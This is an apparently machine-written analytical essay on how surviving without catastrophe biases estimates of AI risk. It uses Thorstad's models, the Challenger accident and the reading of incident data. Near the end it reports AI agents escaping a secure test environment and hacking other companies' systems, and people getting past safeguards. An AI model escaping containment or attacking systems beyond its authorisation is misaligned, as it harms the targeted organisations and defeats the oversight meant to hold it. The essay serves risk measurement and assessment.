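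The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that his point was about expected value. Thorstad's published paper had called the case for a time of perils inconclusive, but an inconclusive case is compatible with a probability of 1 percent, which would be enough to matter if the stakes are vast. That is a fair reply to the paper, though it leaves open whether 1 percent is a reasonable estimate.

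### What a fall through selection cannot supply

Thorstad's mathematics shows why the kind of fall matters. He shows that if the risk per century is constant and people can halve it for the present century only, doing so is worth half a century of human life, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future that follows is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel exactly.

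The result holds at every constant risk, so it also holds for any mixture of constant risks, provided that people can halve the risk in all of them. If two worlds are equally likely, with risks of 20 percent and 0.1 percent per century, the expected future is about 500 centuries. Using the average risk of 10 percent would give only 9. Halving this century's risk is still worth half a century, because the longer future lies almost entirely in the safer world, where there is little risk to remove.

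A real fall in risk can make reducing the present risk much more valuable. In one of Thorstad's examples, the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays constant. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value drops back to about a tenth of a century, because people are very unlikely to survive until the safe period. Shulman is right that compounding a single rate gives absurd forecasts, but the argument that people can protect a long and valuable future still needs the mechanism Thorstad asks for.

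Growth in numbers is one mechanism whose mathematics has been worked out. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if it spreads into enough separate groups fast enough. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance of destruction per century, and the number of settlements doubles every century, with lost ones replaced. The chance of losing all of them in the same century is 10 percent at first, then 1 percent, then 0.01 percent, and the total risk over the whole future is about 11 percent.

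That calculation assumes the settlements fail independently. If some common cause has even a 1 percent chance per century of destroying all of them at once, the cumulative hazard again grows without limit. An AI system able to travel or communicate between settlements might be such a cause. It might also end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions that possibility in a footnote but sets it aside, on the grounds that it raises too many questions about AI for one paper to settle.

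## When is the fall mistaken for progress in AI safety?

Selection and a real fall in the hazard both lower an assessor's estimate, so people can easily credit safety work with a fall that came from selection. They can also attribute a real fall to selection and conclude that successful safety work has failed.

### Giving safety work credit for survival

Suppose people in the two-world example open a safety institute in year zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, the estimated hazard has fallen from 5.05 to 2.78 percent a year, and the director announces that the risk has almost halved since the institute opened. The figures are correct, but ten years without a catastrophe would have lowered the estimate just as much if the institute had done no work.

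Assessors can avoid mistaking the fall for progress by writing down their prior at the start and calculating how far survival alone would lower their estimate each year. Only a fall beyond that counts as progress. Years without a catastrophe can't produce this further fall, because the calculation already includes them, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as tests showing that AI systems now behave differently.

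Even then, the additional fall understates the improvement. Suppose the institute halves the hazard in both worlds from the start, and assessors know this from other evidence. Their estimate after ten years is 1.92 percent, only 31 percent below the 2.78 percent that survival alone would have produced. Dangerous worlds are more likely to last when their hazard is lower, so selection removes fewer of them. To measure the improvement, assessors have to compare the hazard within each world, with and without the institute.

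One of Gan's models makes that kind of comparison for a policy that moves some of a leading AI company's computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a very dangerous scenario, and from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous one. In both, the cumulative hazard falls by almost half. That would be a real fall, but it follows from an assumption about how well safety research works. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so the director of a real institute who claimed to have halved the risk would have no measurement to support it.

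### Counting the same years twice

The quiet decade has already lowered the estimate to 2.78 percent. An assessor might then treat the same decade as evidence that current safety methods work, and lower the estimate again. Counting the ten years twice gives 1.30 percent, which is the correct estimate after twenty quiet years.

A discount is legitimate if it rests on evidence that would help distinguish the safer world from the dangerous one even if we already knew that no catastrophe had happened. Suppose researchers develop a test of AI systems' goals. After ten quiet years, the leading systems have a 90 percent chance of passing it in the safer world and a 30 percent chance in the dangerous one. If they pass, the odds of the dangerous world drop to a third of what they were, and the estimate falls from 2.78 to 1.19 percent. The assessor is right to lower the estimate, even though the test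 has made no system safer.

An assessor can also count the same precaution twice. If the hazard of 10 percent a year for the dangerous world was estimated on the assumption that companies will monitor their AI agents, the assessor should not lower it again when the monitoring begins. Assessors can prevent this by listing the precautions already included in the hazard for each world.

### Multiplying benefits from different worlds

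Selection also complicates estimates of how much safety work is worth. In a discussion under one of Thorstad's forum posts, one participant guessed that counting survival as evidence of lower risk makes such work less valuable. Another agreed and passed on a friend's warning that people overestimate its value by combining a large reduction in risk, which assumes a world that will always be dangerous, with a long future, which assumes a world that was never in much danger.

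In the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, with extinction risks of 20 percent and 0.1 percent per century, halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future. Someone who multiplies the average reduction in risk, about 5 percentage points, by the average future survivors can expect, about 500 centuries, wrongly gets 25 centuries.

The correct method is to calculate the benefit within each world and then average, which also shows which worlds contribute most. Suppose a third world, with a probability of 10 percent, has a risk of 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, and the first two worlds share the remaining 90 percent equally. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 10 centuries, almost all of it from the third world. The participants in the discussion also concluded that the important benefits come from worlds that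 are only temporarily vulnerable. Multiplying the averages would give about 30 centuries, which is still three times the correct value.

### When real progress looks like failure

Suppose a safety programme cuts the hazard in the dangerous world from 10 to 5 percent a year and has no effect in the safer world. After ten years the programme ends, and the dangerous world's hazard goes back to 10 percent.

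| Years since the start | Estimated hazard with the programme | Estimated hazard without it | Chance of surviving this long with the programme | Chance of surviving this long without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55% | 5.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 10, just before it ends | 1.96% | 2.78% | 80% | 68% |
| 10, just after it ends | 3.86% | 2.78% | 80% | 68% |
| 20 | 1.94% | 1.30% | 60% | 56% |
| 30 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 53% | 51% |

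Just after the programme ends, survivors face an estimated hazard of 3.9 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent if there had never been a programme. The estimate is higher because the programme helped more civilisations in dangerous worlds survive. Out of 5,000 such civilisations, about 3,030 reach year ten with the programme and only 1,840 without it. In each world, the hazard after year ten is the same with or without the programme, so a critic would be wrong to conclude from the higher estimate that it left people worse off.

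The critic mistakenly compares the hazard among survivors without considering how many survive. The chance of having survived since the start is higher with the programme at every date in the table after year zero.

Vaupel and Yashin give a similar example from medicine, in which half of a population is frail and half is robust. Doctors halve everyone's death rate before the age of 24 and change nothing afterwards. On their figures, the death rate just after 24 is 5.7 percent a year instead of 5.1 percent, because more frail people have lived that long. The doctors who treat children appear to be succeeding while those who treat older people appear to be failing, although nobody's own risk has risen at any age. Vaupel and Yashin warn that officials who take such averages at face value may choose the wrong policy when the policy's effect depends on how individuals respond.

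A lasting safety measure can also appear to lose its effect, as the vaccines did. In the two-world example, it can even appear to raise the hazard. If the safety programme never ended, the estimated hazard after 20 years would be 1.44 percent with the programme and 1.30 percent without it, even though the programme would still be halving the hazard in the dangerous world.

But a safety improvement sometimes really does backfire. Vaupel and Yashin suggest that a cure for lung cancer might lead more people to smoke, and that deaths from heart disease could then rise enough to raise overall mortality. A company might similarly respond to a more reliable AI agent by giving it access to more important systems. The chance of surviving from the start could then fall too, which would distinguish a real failure from an apparent one caused by selection.

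### Withdrawing the worst models

Selection among AI systems works differently, because people choose which systems to remove. Suppose a company offers three models. Models A and B each handle 40 percent of tasks, and model C handles the other 20 percent. Model A causes 2 serious incidents per million tasks, model B causes 3, and model C causes 30. The overall rate is 8 per million. If the company withdraws model C and divides its tasks equally between the other two, the rate drops to 2.5.

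Models A and B are no more reliable than before, so the drop doesn't show whether the company has learned to build safer models. But the public is safer, because people who relied on model C now use a model that causes far fewer incidents. By contrast, when an assessor's calculation no longer includes a dangerous world, nobody has moved from that world to a safer one.

Researchers can separate the two effects by tracking each model's incident rate on a fixed set of tasks. They should also check why model C did badly. If customers used it for riskier work, the other models may have just as many incidents once they take over that work, in which case withdrawing model C would not have improved safety.

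A developer can also withhold a model from the public. According to the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), OpenAI recently did this with its latest model because of safety concerns. Such a decision may prevent incidents among the public without improving the models already in use. If employees continue to run the withheld model, some risk also remains inside the company.

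### The Space Shuttle's safety record

The best-known case of officials treating survival as proof of safety is NASA's Space Shuttle programme. In 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for relying on the success of earlier flights. Reviewers had often accepted a known risk because the Shuttle had flown with it before, and their standards had gradually slipped.

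Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people.

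The Shuttle's record could not show whether the engineers' or the managers' risk estimate was right. The Shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, and if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes was 79 percent. After those successes, someone who had first thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a probability of 44 percent.

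The record also contained warnings. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, and that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred." Likewise, if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

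Such near misses can raise the estimated risk even as successful flights accumulate. Suppose that 24 flights had a 90 percent chance of revealing damage like this if the risk was 1 in 100, and a 5 percent chance if it was 1 in 100,000. The damage and the successful flights together would then raise the probability that the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was correct from 50 to 93 percent. Assessors therefore need to ask whether a system has behaved as its designers intended, as well as whether it has avoided disaster.

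Feynman's account of the Shuttle's main engines shows how redefining failure can improve a record. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Once NASA counted only blades that broke completely, it could say that no engine had failed.

### Who cites the absence of a catastrophe?

Several public figures have used arguments of this kind about AI, though usually alongside other arguments. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, stated that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He was responding in particular to the prediction that one AI system would rapidly improve itself and leave every competitor behind. He pointed out that leading models performed about equally well, and that people still had to guide them and check their work.

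These observations are evidence against scenarios in which a single system was likely to take over by August 2025. They are much weaker evidence about scenarios in which the danger comes from stronger systems built later. Sacks also welcomed competition between developers because it prevents any one of them from dominating. That may be an advantage, but each additional developer also adds to the total hazard.

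In April 2025, the interviewer Chris Anderson asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why members of the company's safety team had left. Altman said, "I would really point to our track record", and added that about a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power* (2025). Anderson objected that a track record was not the issue when the technology's power was growing exponentially. Altman agreed that safety processes had to be in place as the stakes rose, and said that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

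Widespread use provides a lot of evidence about common harms from current models, but much less about the chance of a catastrophe from a future model. Altman's point about learning is stronger, since developers can lower the actual hazard by studying small failures and fixing their causes. But we can't tell whether they have done so from the absence of catastrophes.

Other writers compare AI with earlier scares. In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden lists failed predictions, including the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, before arguing that AI companies should regulate themselves. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* mentions past panics over the printing press and radio, but it also argues that nobody has clearly explained how AI would end the world and that AI companies profit from hype. It still warns of serious risks such as cyberattacks.

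Failed prophecies give us some reason to distrust new ones, but how much depends on how similar they are. A date from an ancient calendar has little in common with a warning from someone who builds AI systems. A prediction also can't fail before its date. Hyden quotes a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned in September 2026 that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, so an uneventful 2026 would not refute him.

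The Korea Times editorial argues for "prudence more than panic" and relies on more than the lack of a catastrophe. It reports that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests, and that recent incidents arose mainly from oversight and engineering flaws that companies know how to fix. If further evidence confirms these claims, they could support the conclusion that the hazard itself has fallen.

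### Evidence that the hazard has really fallen

Researchers can count smaller incidents before and after a safety measure, but they cannot simply compare the totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on at least three things: how often people notice and report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm.

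Changes in the number of tasks, the rate of harm, and the share of incidents reported can obscure one another. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and 40 million in the next. The rate of harm falls from 20 to 10 incidents per million tasks, but the share that people report rises from a quarter to a half. Total incidents then rise from 200 to 400, and reported incidents from 50 to 200, even though the rate of harm has halved.

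| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 200 |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |

Suppose the number of AI tasks quadruples, each task becomes half as dangerous, and the share of incidents that get reported doubles. Reported incidents then quadruple, and reported incidents per task stay the same because better reporting hides the improvement. The actual number of incidents doubles, so the public may face more danger each year even as each use becomes safer. The yearly hazard of catastrophe could rise in the same way.

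*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that tries to separate these effects. The model combines incident reports with estimates of how much people use each kind of system. It corrects for reports that arrive days or months after an event, and uses Google search trends to estimate how much of a surge in reports comes from public attention.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds that usage is rising much faster than incidents. It calls this result robust but cautions against drawing stronger conclusions from it. Its incident index mixes actual harm with near misses, misuse attempts that companies stopped, and lawsuits. Its usage data come mostly from consumer products, although the study is mainly about agents and business use. A large increase in ordinary chatbot conversations could therefore lower the average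 incident rate without agents becoming any safer.

Detecting a change in the rate of rare events takes a great deal of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that showing a difference in severe outcomes between automated driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose AI agents cause one serious incident per million tasks. To have a good chance of detecting that a safety measure had halved that rate, researchers would need about 50 million tasks before the measure and another 50 million after it.

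Repeated tests can provide evidence sooner. A tester can run the old and new versions of a system many times on the same tasks, with the same tools and safeguards. If the old version scores differently when retested at the later date, something about the test has probably changed. Feynman described similar evidence for the Shuttle's engines. Of 16 serious problems in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 occurred in the first half. Engineers had investigated the faults and apparently fixed many of them, which was a reason to believe the engines had improved. Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds.

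The effect of a safety measure is easier to identify if companies or countries introduce it at different times. Suppose one company starts to monitor its agents in January, another in July and a third a year later. If each company's incident rate falls only after its own monitoring begins, the monitoring is a likely cause. If all three rates fall in January, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as less press attention. Choosing the order at random would be better, because companies often introduce safety measures just after an unusually bad period, when their incident rates would probably have fallen anyway.

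These methods all measure events that might precede a catastrophe, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, rather than the hazard of catastrophe itself. If escapes become half as common but each is three times as likely to lead to a catastrophe, the hazard from escapes rises by half. Researchers therefore also need evidence about how close each incident came to catastrophe and whether people could have stopped it in time.

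### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Much of the public record for 2025 comes from databases that outsiders compiled. By that October, the crowdsourced AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cautions that such databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several serious incidents that developers themselves disclosed between July and September 2026. OpenAI revealed that AI agents had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly got around its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development. OpenAI later announced more breaches, and Google disclosed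 that its Gemini models had hacked into three companies' systems.

Reporting and testing also changed, so these disclosures alone don't show that the hazard rose. A company's own investigation can uncover events that no journalist would have found. Some of the incidents happened during tests, and developers create more opportunities for such incidents when they run more tests or give agents more freedom in them. If developers then suspend such tests, the number of incidents may drop without any model becoming safer.

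Delays in reporting can also create a false fall. Google disclosed the hacking in September, but it took place in May, so a chart of incidents by date made in August would have left it out. The most recent months on such a chart will usually look quieter than they were, because some of their incidents have not yet been reported.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides another kind of evidence by testing advanced models itself. Dangerous behaviour in a simulated test harms nobody, but it can show what a model might do elsewhere. How often it appears depends partly on which tasks the testers set and which safeguards they leave on. These results should not be counted with harm to the public, and a change from one year to the next means little unless the testers ran the same test on both years' models.

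The incidents are informative even without a reliable rate. A single escape shows that agents can get out of an environment their developer considered secure. It is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that such escapes are almost impossible, just as the damaged seals were evidence against the managers' estimate for the Shuttle. An assessor who updates only on the absence of a catastrophe ignores this evidence.

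The Korea Times attributes most of these incidents to flaws that companies know how to fix. Developers could test this explanation. If it is right, escapes should become rarer when a developer repairs its test environment and runs the same agents on the same tasks. Escapes at other companies should become rarer only after those companies make similar repairs.
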